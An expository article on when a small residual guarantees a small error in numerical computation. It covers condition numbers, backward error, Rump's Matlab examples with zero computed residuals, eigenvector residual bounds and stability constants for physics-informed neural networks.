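# When a Small Residual Guarantees a Small Error, and When a Passed Check Misleads

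## What a residual measures and what it leaves unknown

In numerical analysis, a residual is what is left over when somebody puts a candidate answer into the equation it should satisfy. For the equation 3x = 12 and the candidate x = 3.9, the left side comes to 11.7, so the residual is 0.3. The true error is the distance between the candidate and the correct answer, which here is 0.1. Scientists and engineers rely on residuals because the equations they hand to computers mostly have no answer that anyone knows beforehand. Nobody can compare the computed answer with the true one, but anybody can put it back into the equation and look at what remains. The natural hope is that an answer which nearly satisfies the equation is nearly right. Whether it is depends on the equation, and a similar doubt hangs over many other checks that stand in for the truth, tests of AI answers among them. (Statisticians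 use "residual" for something else, the gap between an observed value and the value that a fitted model gives for it.)

Most problems of this kind fit the form F(x) = b, where x is the unknown, b is the data, and F is the rule that should turn x into b. The unknown may be one number, a list of numbers or an entire function, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate. For a candidate solution x̄, the residual is r = b − F(x̄), and the true error is the size of x − x̄. The textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* notes that the error is the natural thing to study, but normally nobody can compute it because it depends on the exact solution. The residual depends only on the data, the rule and the candidate.

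### Putting a size on an error

If the unknown is a list of numbers, so is the error, and calling it small requires a rule, called a norm, for turning the list into one number that measures its size. *What Is a Vector Norm?* (Higham, 2021) gives the requirements: only the all-zero list has size zero, doubling every entry doubles the size, and the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. Three norms cover most uses. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among the entries, the sum norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares.

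Two norms can rank the same two errors differently. Suppose one candidate is off by 0.001 in each of a million entries, and another is off by 0.5 in a single entry and exact elsewhere. In the maximum norm, the first error is 0.001 and the second is 0.5. In the Euclidean norm, the first is 1 and the second is still 0.5. For a list of n entries, the sum norm is at most n times the maximum norm, which limits how far the two can differ when the list is short. Functions have no such limit. A spike of height 1 has maximum size 1 however thin it is, but its average size approaches zero as it gets thinner.

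The absolute size of a residual also depends on how the equation is scaled. Dividing both sides by a thousand divides the residual by a thousand without improving the candidate. The usual remedy is to work with ratios. The course note *The residual vector for Ax = b* defines the relative residual as the size of r divided by the size of b, and the relative error as the size of x − x̄ divided by the size of x. Rescaling the whole equation does not change the relative residual.

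### The same residual, two different errors

Take two equations in two unknowns:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 0.0001y = 0.0001, so the only solution is x = 1, y = 1. The candidate (2, 0) satisfies the first equation exactly, and in the second it gives a left side of 2 instead of 2.0001. The residual is therefore (0, 0.0001), about one part in twenty thousand of the data, but both unknowns are wrong by 1, an error of 100 percent.

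If a candidate leaves residuals r₁ and r₂, its errors e₁ in x and e₂ in y satisfy the original equations with the residuals on the right-hand side: e₁ + e₂ = r₁ and e₁ + 1.0001e₂ = r₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives e₂ = 10,000 × (r₂ − r₁). The first equation's residual can stay small even when e₂ is large, because e₁ nearly cancels e₂. For residuals of a given size, the error is largest when their signs are opposite. The candidate (−1.0001, 3) misses each equation by 0.0001 but misses the true x by 2.0001. Its error is 20,001 times its residual in the maximum norm, the largest ratio possible for this system.

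For comparison, the system x + y = 2, x − y = 0 also has the solution (1, 1). Only the candidate (0.99995, 1.00005) leaves the residual (0, 0.0001), and it is wrong by 0.00005 in each unknown. The errors in this system are e₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and e₂ = (r₁ − r₂)/2, so the error never exceeds the residual in the maximum norm.

The lecture notes *Error Bounds for Linear Systems of Equations* (2013) explain this geometrically. With two unknowns, each equation is a line in the plane, and the solution is the point where the lines cross. If the lines are perpendicular, shifting one of them slightly moves the crossing by the same amount. If they are almost parallel, the crossing moves much farther. Many systems lie between these extremes. In one example from the notes, a dish holds two kinds of cells that multiply at different known rates, and the number of each kind at the start must be worked out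 from two total counts taken an hour apart. The error can be up to 7.18 times the residual in the Euclidean norm, so a proposed split that matches one count and misses the other by one cell can be off by up to about seven cells.

Real software has produced worse than (2, 0). *Linear Systems in Matlab with Zero Residual* (Rump, 2018) describes a two-by-two system whose coefficients have eight or nine digits. Releases of the numerical package Matlab from 2008 through 2015 solved it without warning and returned an answer about half the size of the true one. Matlab's computed residual was exactly zero. In exact arithmetic, a zero residual would have meant the answer was right, since the system has only one solution, but arithmetic with about sixteen digits had rounded the actual residual to zero.

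### The inequality and the five questions

The two small systems differ in one number, the C in

true error ≤ C × residual.

This C is called the stability constant. It depends on the problem and on the norms used for the two sides. In the maximum norm, it is 20,001 for the first system and 1 for the second. When F is multiplication by an invertible matrix A, x − x̄ = A⁻¹r, so C is the norm of A⁻¹. The condition number is the corresponding constant for relative errors and residuals. Researchers in other fields found the same inequality independently and gave C other names. Mathematicians who study functional equations call it an Ulam constant, after Stanisław Ulam, who asked in a 1940 talk whether a map that almost preserves the structure of a group must be close to one that preserves it exactly. In optimization it is called a Hoffman constant, after Hoffman's 1952 work on linear inequalities.

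Whether anyone can use the inequality depends on five things: whether there is exactly one solution, how large C is, which norms the inequality holds in, whether the residual is measured everywhere, and whether it is the residual of the intended problem.

Even a simple equation can have more than one solution. The equation x² = 4 has the solutions 2 and −2, so if x is the side of a square, the candidate −2 has residual zero and an error of 4. When there are many solutions, a bound may still hold for the distance to the nearest one. As Chaudhry, Monod and Yano (2026) set out in *Explicit Bounds on Hoffman Constants for Sparse Polyhedral Regularizers*, every solvable system of linear equations and inequalities has a Hoffman constant, and the distance from a candidate to the set of solutions is at most that constant times the amount by which the candidate violates the system. This bound is enough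 if any solution will do, as with a timetable, but not if only one particular solution is correct. If the second equation is dropped from the example above, for instance, (1000, −998) satisfies the remaining equation, x + y = 2, exactly.

With one unknown, C is 1 divided by the smallest slope of F on an interval that contains both the solution and the candidate. The course notes *Error bounds for linear algebra, condition numbers, matrix norms, etc* give this rule. For x² = 4, the slope of x² is at least 2 between 1 and 3, so C = 1/2 on that interval. For x² = 0, the slope is zero at the solution and no C works, because the ratio of error to residual grows without limit as the candidate approaches 0. It is 100 for the candidate 0.01 and 10,000 for 0.0001. There is still a weaker bound, since the error equals the square root of the residual. *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with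 Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) relies on stability assumptions of this weaker kind, which bound the error using a power of the residual. It makes them only for a restricted class of candidates, because in most problems of inferring causes from effects they do not hold for all candidates.

For some equations, even the weaker bound doesn't exist. The solutions of y′ = 0 over all time, past and future, are the constants. A candidate that climbs at a millionth of a unit per second has a residual of one millionth everywhere, yet it ends up arbitrarily far from every constant. *The best Ulam constant of the n-th order linear differential operator* (Boutarfass, EL-Fassi and Oukhtite, 2026) gives the general rule. For y′ + λy = f with real λ, a valid C exists exactly when λ is not zero, and the best one is 1/|λ|. Any valid C guarantees a bound, but a larger C makes the bound looser. For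 y′ = y, the first published C was 3, and the best is 1. Residuals are easy to compute, but finding any valid C can be hard, and computing a Hoffman constant exactly can be intractable when the problem includes inequalities.

A bound in one pair of norms does not carry over to another. The wiggle 0.001 × sin(1000t) stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope reaches 1, so a candidate that differs from the true solution by this wiggle has accurate values and slopes that are off by as much as 1. An engineer calculating heat flow through a wall needs the slopes of the temperature. Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2026), in *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations*, tested neural networks that predict solutions of such equations. They found that small residuals on a grid could accompany substantial errors in a norm that includes slopes, even where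 the predicted values were accurate.

Checking a residual only at grid points can also miss nonzero values between them. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) add a ripple to the input of a network that maps functions to functions. The ripple is zero at eight evenly spaced sample points and rises to 0.2 between them. The altered input therefore matches the original at every sample point, but the output shifts by 0.1 everywhere. A residual with the same shape as the ripple would pass a check at all eight points.

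Finally, the residual may belong to the wrong equation, and no stability constant can correct for that. In one test problem, Qiu and colleagues consider heat conduction through a material with sixteen square inclusions. Part of the heat source comes from a field that is constant inside each region and jumps at the edges. When the equation is evaluated point by point, away from the edges, the derivatives of this field are zero, so the field drops out of the residual. The residual then vanishes at the intended solution, but also at the solution of a different problem without the field. A network can therefore drive the residual to zero and still produce the wrong temperature.

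### Certificates, evidence and proxy checks

A certificate is a set of computed quantities that, together with a theorem, proves a bound on the true error or proves that an answer is correct. For example, Hsiang and colleagues show that for the equation −u″ = a on an interval of length L, with prescribed values at both ends, the error in the maximum norm is at most L²/8 times the largest residual, plus the largest mismatch at the ends. If L = 1, the end values are exact and the residual is provably no more than 0.01 at every point, then the candidate is within 0.00125 of the true solution, and proving this doesn't require knowing the true solution. *Certified Reduced-Order Surrogates and Stability Margins in Viscous Incompressible Flow* (2026) notes that "Stability alone is not an estimate," because the constant and the residual must both be computable.

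C can also be estimated by experiment, by solving a few cases where the truth is available, dividing error by residual, and applying the largest ratio to new cases. Qiu and colleagues stress that a constant obtained this way may serve as a practical guide but has no rigorous status. It is often good evidence, but a new case can exceed it. There is still a good argument for relying on such evidence, because a certificate has to allow for the worst case and may be far too pessimistic to be useful. For one of their equations, Qiu and colleagues derive an error bound that can be computed entirely from the candidate, but in their experiments they use the plain residual as the error estimate because the proven bound combines so many worst-case constants.

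Certificates need not be numerical. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how the idea took hold in LEDA, a library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA's developers added a program that decides whether a network of points and links can be drawn flat without crossings, and they tested it on a small number of networks. Two years later a researcher sent them a crossing-free drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. They changed the program so that every "yes" comes with a drawing and every "no" with a part of the network that provably cannot be drawn without crossings. The user can check either one without trusting the program, but must still rely on the checking step, which can also be faulty. A published checker for another LEDA problem omitted one of the conditions it was supposed to test.

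A residual is one kind of proxy check, a computable test that people use in place of a property they cannot measure directly. Casting out nines, an old proxy check for multiplication, replaces each number by its digit sum, repeating until one digit remains. For 12 × 13 = 156, the left side becomes 3 × 4 = 12, which reduces to 3, and 156 also reduces to 3, so the answer passes. The wrong answer 165 also reduces to 3 and passes. A failure is much more informative, because a correct product never fails. Large residuals are likewise more informative than small ones. In the nearly parallel system, a residual of 1 and the coefficients are enough to prove that some unknown is wrong by at least about a half, whereas a residual of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 2.

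## Linear systems and eigenvalues: condition number and backward error

For a system of linear equations, the residual gives both a lower and an upper bound on the error. The system can be written as Ax = b, where A is a square matrix of coefficients, x is the list of unknowns and b is the list of right-hand sides. The norm of the matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which multiplying by A can increase the size of a list. In the maximum norm, ‖A‖ is the largest total obtained by adding up the absolute values of the entries in each row.

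Since b = Ax, the residual r = b − Ax̄ equals A(x − x̄), and so x − x̄ = A⁻¹r. These two equations give two inequalities:

‖r‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x − x̄‖
‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖

In the same way, b = Ax gives ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖, and x = A⁻¹b gives ‖x‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖b‖. To get an upper limit on the relative error, multiply ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖ by ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖ and divide by ‖b‖ ‖x‖. Multiplying the other two inequalities and dividing in the same way gives the lower limit. Together:

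(1/κ) × ‖r‖/‖b‖ ≤ ‖x − x̄‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ × ‖r‖/‖b‖, where κ = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖.

The number κ is the condition number of the matrix. It is never less than 1, and if it equals 1, the relative error and the relative residual are equal. For the two small systems of the previous section, κ is 2 when the lines are perpendicular and about 40,000 when they are nearly parallel. *Conditioning of linear systems* gives the rule of thumb that solving a system with a condition number of 10ᵗ loses about t correct digits. The lecture notes *Backward error and condition number of linear systems of equations* state that, in the Euclidean norm, 1/κ is the smallest relative change to A that makes it singular, so that the system no longer has exactly one solution.

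The relative error of a candidate solution can be as large as the condition number times the relative residual. The textbook chapter *Linear Equations* gives the system 4.1x + 2.8y = 4.1, 9.7x + 6.6y = 9.7, with solution (1, 0) and condition number 2,249.4 in the sum norm. The candidate (0.34, 0.97) misses the first equation by 0.01 and satisfies the second exactly. Its relative residual is 0.01/13.8, or 0.07 percent, and its relative error is 163 percent, 2,249.4 times as large.

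The lower limit is also attainable, so an accurate answer can have a large relative residual. The system x = 0, 0.001y = 0.001 has solution (0, 1) and condition number 1,000. The candidate (0.001, 1) has an error of 0.1 percent but a relative residual of 100 percent. The same thing happens in real computations. In *The Influence of the Right-Hand Side on the Accuracy of Linear System Solution*, Banoczi, Chiu and colleagues solved test systems with condition numbers between about 10⁵ and 10⁷, in arithmetic with about seven digits. For one 40-by-40 matrix and a suitably chosen b, the relative residual was 5 percent while the relative error was about one part in ten million. They warn that an iterative program that runs until ‖r‖/‖b‖ is small may never stop, and recommend comparing ‖r‖ with ‖A‖ ‖x̄‖ instead.

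### Five equations with residuals of 0.00001

The handout *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system* uses a five-by-five matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(i + j). It resembles the Hilbert matrix, a standard example of bad conditioning, whose entries are 1/(i + j − 1). The right-hand sides are 0.882, 0.744, 0.618, 0.521 and 0.447. The handout's candidate solution satisfies every equation to within 0.00001, and its residuals alternate in sign, starting with positive.

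| Unknown | True value | Candidate | Error | Error if all five residuals were +0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.52 | −2.9067 | 0.3867 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 5.04 | 9.4542 | −4.4142 | −0.0042 |
| 3 | 2.52 | −12.4152 | 14.9352 | 0.0168 |
| 4 | 7.56 | 26.9892 | −19.4292 | −0.0252 |
| 5 | −10.08 | −18.6606 | 8.5806 | 0.0126 |

The third unknown even has the wrong sign. The error in the fourth unknown is the sum of the residuals, each multiplied by the corresponding entry in the fourth row of the inverse matrix (−15,120, 176,400, −604,800, 793,800, −352,800). Because the residuals alternate in sign just as the row does, all five products are negative and add up to −19.4292. If the residuals all had the same sign, the products would almost cancel. The last column gives the errors in that case, and the largest is about 770 times smaller, although the residuals are the same size. Certain combinations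 of errors in the unknowns are weakly controlled, because the matrix nearly cancels them and even a large one in the candidate barely changes the residual.

In the maximum norm, the condition number is about 2.8 million and the relative residual is about 0.000011. The two-sided bound therefore puts the relative error between 4 × 10⁻¹² and 32, and the actual value is 1.9. The upper limit is too high by a factor of about 17 because the derivation replaces ‖x‖ with ‖b‖/‖A‖, which is far smaller here. The absolute bound, ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖, is 19.4292, which equals the largest error in the table.

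A solution computed with sixteen digits would be much more accurate than this candidate because its residual would be far below 0.00001. It would typically lose six or seven digits and keep nine or ten. To guarantee that every unknown in this system is within 0.01 of its true value, the largest residual must be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

### Backward error

A candidate that does not solve the given system may still solve a slightly different one exactly. The backward error is the size of the smallest change to the problem that makes the candidate exactly right. For a linear system, it is the smallest ε for which some changes ΔA and Δb satisfy

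(A + ΔA)x̄ = b + Δb, with ‖ΔA‖ ≤ ε‖A‖ and ‖Δb‖ ≤ ε‖b‖.

Finding it looks like a search over all possible changes, but Rigal and Gaches (1967), in *On the compatibility of a given solution with the data of a linear system*, gave a formula:

backward error = ‖r‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x̄‖ + ‖b‖).

Rearranging the condition gives r = ΔA x̄ − Δb, so ‖r‖ is at most ε(‖A‖ ‖x̄‖ + ‖b‖), and no ε below the formula's value can work. To complete the proof, we need changes ΔA and Δb that achieve this value. Higham and Higham (1992), in *Backward Error and Condition of Structured Linear Systems*, construct them by splitting the residual between A and b in proportion to ‖A‖ ‖x̄‖ and ‖b‖. The formula can be computed from the system and the candidate, and it does not contain the condition number.

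For the five-by-five example, the formula gives 0.00001/(1.45 × 26.99 + 0.88), or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Changes of one part in four million would therefore make the wrong candidate an exact solution. Rounding the matrix's fractions to six decimal places, such as 1/3 to 0.333333, changes the matrix by about twice as much.

*What Is Backward Error?* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that the relative error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. In the example, that product is 0.70, and the error divided by the size of the candidate is 0.72. The rule separates the effect of the condition number, which is the same whatever method is used to solve the problem, from the effect of the backward error, which depends on the method.

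A good algorithm can guarantee a small backward error but not a small true error, because a computer rounds the data as soon as it stores them. *Linear Equations* describes a system with condition number 10¹² in which one coefficient is 0.1, which has no exact binary form, and all the other numbers are integers. Even if the computer solved the stored system exactly, the answer could differ from the true one in the fourth significant digit, and no algorithm that starts from the stored numbers can undo that error.

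An algorithm can keep the error it adds no larger than the error from storing the data. James Wilkinson developed the analysis of this in the 1950s and 1960s, and his main success was with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until only one unknown remains, then works back through the equations to find the rest. With partial pivoting, it also reorders the equations so that each step divides by the largest coefficient available. Wilkinson proved that the computed answer exactly solves a system with a slightly altered matrix, and in all but rare cases the alterations are about as large as rounding errors. According to the textbook chapter, "Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting is guaranteed to produce small residuals." The residuals are small relative to the coefficients, the intermediate coefficients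 that arise during elimination and the computed solution. Newer methods have similar guarantees. *A modular framework for the backward error analysis of GMRES* (Buttari, Higham and colleagues, 2024) studies them for GMRES, a widely used solver that improves its answer step by step.

An example from *Linear Equations* shows why the residual stays small even when the answer is worthless. The system is

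0.780x + 0.563y = 0.217
0.913x + 0.659y = 0.254

and the true solution is (1, −1). On an imaginary computer with three decimal digits, elimination reduces the system to 0.001y = 0.001, where both numbers are nothing but rounding error. So y comes out as 1. The computer then chooses x to satisfy the second equation, which gives −0.443. The first equation is almost a multiple of the second, so any pair that nearly satisfies one nearly satisfies the other. Both signs are wrong, but the residuals are only about 0.0005. The near-singularity that ruined the answer also made the residual small.

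A small backward error is often enough. Higham and Higham recommend comparing it with the uncertainty in the data. Suppose the five right-hand sides in the earlier example were measurements, correct to three decimals. Each could be off by 0.0005, which is fifty times the candidate's residual. The candidate would fit the measurements as well as the supposed true solution does, and nobody could tell from the data which was right. The fourth unknown could be off by as much as 971. Better measurements or more knowledge about the unknowns would help, but a better algorithm would not.

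The comparison is fair only if the changes could really have occurred. Take x = 1 and 0.000001y = 0.000001, with the candidate (1, 2). Its backward error is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ in the maximum norm, because 0.000001 is small next to the largest coefficient. But the second equation alone gives y = 1, and making y = 2 correct would require changing its coefficients by a third. Higham and Higham therefore also discuss a componentwise backward error, which limits the change to each coefficient in proportion to that coefficient's size. Oettli and Prager introduced this measure in 1964, and for this candidate it is 1/3. It also keeps zero coefficients at zero, so the changes cannot link two quantities that are unrelated in the original system. Some matrices have further structure, such as equal entries along every diagonal, and the nearest system that a candidate solves may still lack it.

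### A computed residual of exactly zero

Exact coefficients leave no data uncertainty to appeal to. The two-by-two system from Rump in the previous section is

64,919,121x − 159,018,721y = 1
41,869,520.5x − 102,558,961y = 0

and its solution is x = 205,117,922, y = 83,739,041. The 2012 release of Matlab returned about 106.0 million and 43.3 million. The condition number is about 8 × 10¹⁶, and Matlab's numbers carry about sixteen digits, so the rule of thumb leaves no correct digits at all.

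When Matlab checked its answer in the first equation, each of the two products was about 7 × 10¹⁵. Double-precision numbers of that size are 1 apart, so Matlab rounded both products to whole numbers. Their difference was exactly 1, the required right-hand side, but the two roundings together can hide a residual of up to 1.

The exact residual cannot have been close to zero. The norm of A⁻¹ is about 523 million in the maximum norm, and the answer was wrong by about 99 million, so at least one equation must have had a residual of 0.19 or more. Computing the residual with more digits does not solve the problem here, because a solution that is right to sixteen digits can have a larger exact residual than Matlab's wrong answer. Replacing x in the correct solution with the next larger number that the format can hold changes x only in its seventeenth digit, but the coefficients are so large that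 this leaves a residual of 1.9 in the first equation.

According to Rump, Matlab's answers to this system are about the best a numerical algorithm can produce at this precision. Their backward errors are around 10⁻¹⁷, well below the size of a single rounding error, and the componentwise backward errors are just as small. Releases from 2016 onwards still get the system wrong, but they issue a warning. In another of Rump's examples, with five unknowns, the computed residual is exactly zero in both the 2012 and 2017 releases, yet their answers have opposite signs in every unknown. The true values are roughly ten times as large as those from the 2017 release. Both releases warn that the matrix might be ill-conditioned.

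Rump also shows the reverse case, in which the better answer has the worse residual. The task is to invert a three-by-three matrix A with condition number about 9 × 10¹⁷. The residual of an approximate inverse R is I − RA, where I is the identity matrix, because RA would equal I if R were exact. The entries of Matlab's inverse are off by up to 23 percent, and its residual has norm 0.26. The exact inverse, with each entry rounded to the nearest floating-point number, has a residual of norm 23.1.

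The pattern of the errors explains this. Every entry of Matlab's inverse is about 0.77 times the true entry, so the error is nearly a multiple of the true inverse, and multiplying it by A leaves only a small residual. The rounded exact inverse has much smaller errors, but its entries are as large as 5.8 × 10¹⁷, so rounding can still change one by dozens. These changes follow no such pattern, and multiplying by A does not remove them. The residual of 0.26 still proves that A has an inverse, because it is less than 1. The rounded exact inverse is much more accurate, but its residual of 23.1 is too large to prove this.

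The ten-by-ten Hilbert matrix has a lower condition number, about 1.6 × 10¹³, but an even larger mismatch between residual and error. Matlab's 2013 release computed an inverse that was right to within 0.003 percent in every entry, but its residual had norm 148,000. The 2017 release computed a slightly less accurate inverse whose residual had norm 0.0002.

### A wrong answer that the residual would expose

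Rump's most puzzling example has 65 equations and a condition number of only 29.5. It comes from the differential equation x′ = x − 1 on the interval from 0 to 40, where x must have the same value at both ends. The solution is x = 1, and the 65 unknowns are the values of x at evenly spaced points, so all of them should be 1. The 2012 release of Matlab computes the first forty or so correctly, but later values drift away from 1 and near the end include −11.6, −23.3 and −93.1. Every release Rump tried from 1999 to 2017 gave a similarly bad answer without a warning.

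The trouble comes from the elimination. The last unknown appears in every equation, and each elimination step multiplies its coefficients in the remaining equations by about 1.9. After more than sixty steps, coefficients that started no larger than 1 have grown to about 6.5 × 10¹⁷. The computer keeps only sixteen digits, so it loses the original information when adding it to numbers of that size. In the worst case, elimination with partial pivoting can double the coefficients at every step. Moler (2014), in *Gaussian Elimination with Partial Pivoting*, describes such cases as so unlikely that the method remains the basis of Matlab's matrix computations.

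Rump writes that neither the condition number nor the residual gives any hint of a problem here. For the condition number, that is true: 29.5 is a reassuring value, and correct. For the residual, it cannot be true, and the two-sided bound together with Rump's own printed values proves it. The upper half of the bound, turned around, says that

relative residual ≥ relative error / κ.

The 65 true values are all 1, so their Euclidean norm is √65, or about 8.06. The errors in the 2012 answer have a norm of about 98.3, almost all of it from the last few entries, so the relative error is about 12.2. Dividing this by 29.5 gives 0.41, so the exact residual must be at least 41 percent of the right-hand side, whatever the details of the matrix. The same calculation gives at least 23 percent for the 2017 answer.

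Rump also prints the short program that builds the matrix, so the residual can be computed directly. For the 2012 answer, it is about 52 percent of b. The failure is visible in the last equation alone, which amounts to requiring that the average of x over the interval be 1. Its right-hand side is −40, but substituting Matlab's answer into the left-hand side gives about +45. Unlike in the two-by-two system, rounding in the check cannot hide the discrepancy, because the coefficients are about 1 in size or smaller and the unknowns are below 100.

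The backward error is also large: it must be at least about 3 percent, whereas a normal run of elimination would give something like 10⁻¹⁶. The algorithm failed on an easy problem, and residuals detect this kind of failure well. When κ is small, a bad answer leaves a large residual because the residual tightly constrains every component of the error.

Rump's recommended repair also depends on the residual. The program computes r = b − Ax̄, solves Ad = r by the same elimination, and adds d to the answer. One correction reduces the error to about 10⁻¹⁵ in every release from 2008 to 2017. The correction changes one of the unknowns by 94, but it would have been close to zero if the residual had been close to zero.

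In practice, checking a solution requires both the residual and the condition number. The failure in the two-by-two system can't be detected from the residual alone, nor the one in the system of 65 equations from the condition number alone. Computing A⁻¹ just to find κ takes about three times as much work as solving the system, so software usually estimates κ instead.

### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

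An eigenvector of a matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. In a model of a vibrating bridge, for example, the eigenvalues give the frequencies at which the bridge can vibrate, and the eigenvectors give the shapes it takes. A candidate solution has two parts, a trial eigenvalue μ and a trial eigenvector u, scaled to have Euclidean length 1. Its residual is r = Au − μu. Ipsen (1997), in *Computing an Eigenvector with Inverse Iteration*, interprets ‖r‖ as a backward error, the norm of the smallest change to A that makes μ and u an exact eigenvalue and eigenvector.

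If A is symmetric, meaning that its entries mirror each other across the diagonal, the residual alone is enough to certify the eigenvalue. Some eigenvalue of A lies within ‖r‖ of μ, and no condition number enters. The proof uses the fact that a symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. Write u as a combination of them with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. Then

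‖r‖² = c₁²(λ₁ − μ)² + c₂²(λ₂ − μ)² + …

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared distances from μ to the eigenvalues, so it is at least as large as the smallest squared distance. If ‖r‖ is 10⁻¹⁰, then some eigenvalue is within 10⁻¹⁰ of μ.

The same residual may give no information about the error in the eigenvector. Let A have rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1), where ε is small and positive. Its eigenvalues are 1 + ε and 1 − ε, and its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose the approximate eigenvalue is μ = 1 and the approximate eigenvector is u = (1, 0). The residual is (0, ε), with norm ε, and both eigenvalues are ε away from μ, the largest distance the bound allows. But u makes an angle of 45 degrees with both eigenvectors, which is as far as a direction in the plane can be from the nearer of the two. Reducing ε makes the residual arbitrarily small, but the angle stays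 at 45 degrees.

What is missing is a gap between the eigenvalues. Let γ be the distance from μ to the nearest eigenvalue other than the one being sought, and let θ be the angle between u and the eigenvector being sought. The terms of the sum that belong to the other eigenvalues add up to at least γ² sin²θ, so

sin θ ≤ ‖r‖/γ.

In the example, γ is also ε, so the bound reduces to sin θ ≤ 1, which is always true. Changing the second row to (ε, 2) moves the other eigenvalue to just above 2. The same trial values still give a residual of norm ε, but now γ is at least 1, so the angle is at most about ε. An engineer who needs only a frequency of the bridge can rely on the residual, but one who needs the shape of the vibration must also know that no other frequency is nearby.

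Without symmetry, a small residual doesn't guarantee even an accurate eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (0.5, 1000) and (0, 1) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1. If μ = 0 and u is the unit vector in the direction (−2000, 1), then Au is about (0, 0.0005). The residual is therefore about 0.0005, but the nearest eigenvalue is 0.5 away, a thousand times the residual. For matrices that, like this one, have a full set of eigenvectors, Ipsen shows that the distance from μ to the nearest eigenvalue is at most ‖r‖ times the condition number of the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors. That condition number is large here because the two eigenvectors point in almost the same direction.

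Some matrices do not have a full set of eigenvectors, and for them no such constant exists. The standard example is a Jordan block. The ten-by-ten version used here has ones just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it moves every entry of a list up one place and puts a zero at the bottom. After ten multiplications nothing is left, so the only eigenvalue is 0. Take μ = 0.1 and the list

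1, 0.1, 0.01, …, 10⁻⁹.

Moving the entries of the list 1, 0.1, …, 10⁻⁹ up one place gives 0.1, 0.01, …, 10⁻⁹, 0. Multiplying the list by 0.1 gives 0.1, 0.01, …, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹⁰. The two results differ only in the last place, so the residual is 10⁻¹⁰ (slightly less once the list is scaled to length 1). The eigenvalue is wrong by 0.1, a billion times the residual.

The value 0.1 has a backward error of at most 10⁻¹⁰, because putting 10⁻¹⁰ in the bottom left corner of the matrix makes 0.1 an exact eigenvalue. A change of 10⁻¹⁶, the size of an ordinary rounding error, moves an eigenvalue from 0 to about 0.025. A small residual still gives a guarantee, but a weak one. Ipsen's lower bound on the residual for a block of order m is a moderate constant times the mth power of the distance to the eigenvalue. For this block and a distance of 0.1, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, so the trial values above come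 within a factor of about 2.4 of the worst case. To guarantee the eigenvalue to two decimal places, the residual would have to be around 10⁻²⁰ or less.

Ipsen also constructs a case in which the residual misleads as a measure of progress. The matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, with ones on the diagonal and −2 just above it, so its only eigenvalue is 1. Inverse iteration solves a linear system at each step to bring the trial eigenvector closer to a true one. With the trial eigenvalue fixed at 0, the first step gives a residual of about 10⁻³⁰¹, although the eigenvalue is wrong by 1. The second step brings the vector slightly closer to the true eigenvector, but the residual rises to about 0.001.

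## Differential equations: stability and the choice of norm

When the unknown is a function, the residual is a function too. The steady temperature u(x) along a heated rod satisfies −u″ = f, where f(x) is the heat supplied at point x and u″ is the second derivative of u. A candidate v leaves the residual r(x) = f(x) + v″(x), which can be small at one end of the rod and large at the other. If v doesn't satisfy the conditions at the ends of the rod, those mismatches are also residuals. The usual single measure of the size of r is its L² norm, the square root of the integral of r², which on an interval of length 1 is the root-mean-square value of r.

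The candidate v exactly solves the equation with source f − r, so the residual is a backward error confined to the source. A stability estimate limits how much this change in the source can change the solution: for every candidate in a stated class, the norm of u − v is at most C times the norm of r. The estimate is a property of the equation and holds whatever method produced v. It needs its own proof, and *StablePDENet* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small training loss does not imply it.

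The training loss here is that of a physics-informed neural network (PINN), which takes a position (and a time, if the problem has one) as input and returns the candidate solution's value there. Software differentiates the network exactly, puts the derivatives into the equation, and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss. The standard loss is the squared L² norm of the residual plus the squared mismatches in the boundary and initial conditions. Training never brings it to zero, so the stability constant determines how large the error can be when the loss is, say, one millionth.

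### A constant shift

Lee (2026), in *When and Why Can Integral Constraints Improve the Accuracy*, gives a simple equation for which it may be worth very little:

−u″ + εu = f for 0 < x < 1, with u′(0) = u′(1) = 0 and 0 < ε ≤ 1.

This could describe a rod with insulated ends that leaks heat to its surroundings along its length, at a rate ε times its temperature. Adding a constant c to the true solution leaves the slopes and the second derivative unchanged. Only the leak term changes, so the residual has size εc everywhere and the loss is ε²c². With ε = 0.01 and c = 1, the loss is 0.0001 and the error is 1.

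Any error that satisfies the end conditions is a sum of a constant and multiples of the waves cos(πx), cos(2πx), cos(3πx) and so on. The left side of the equation multiplies the constant by ε, cos(πx) by π² + ε (about 9.9), and cos(2πx) by about 39.5. The stability constant in the L² norm is therefore exactly 1/ε, and a constant shift is the only error that the residual controls weakly. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 when ε = 0.01, training must bring the loss down to 10⁻⁸.

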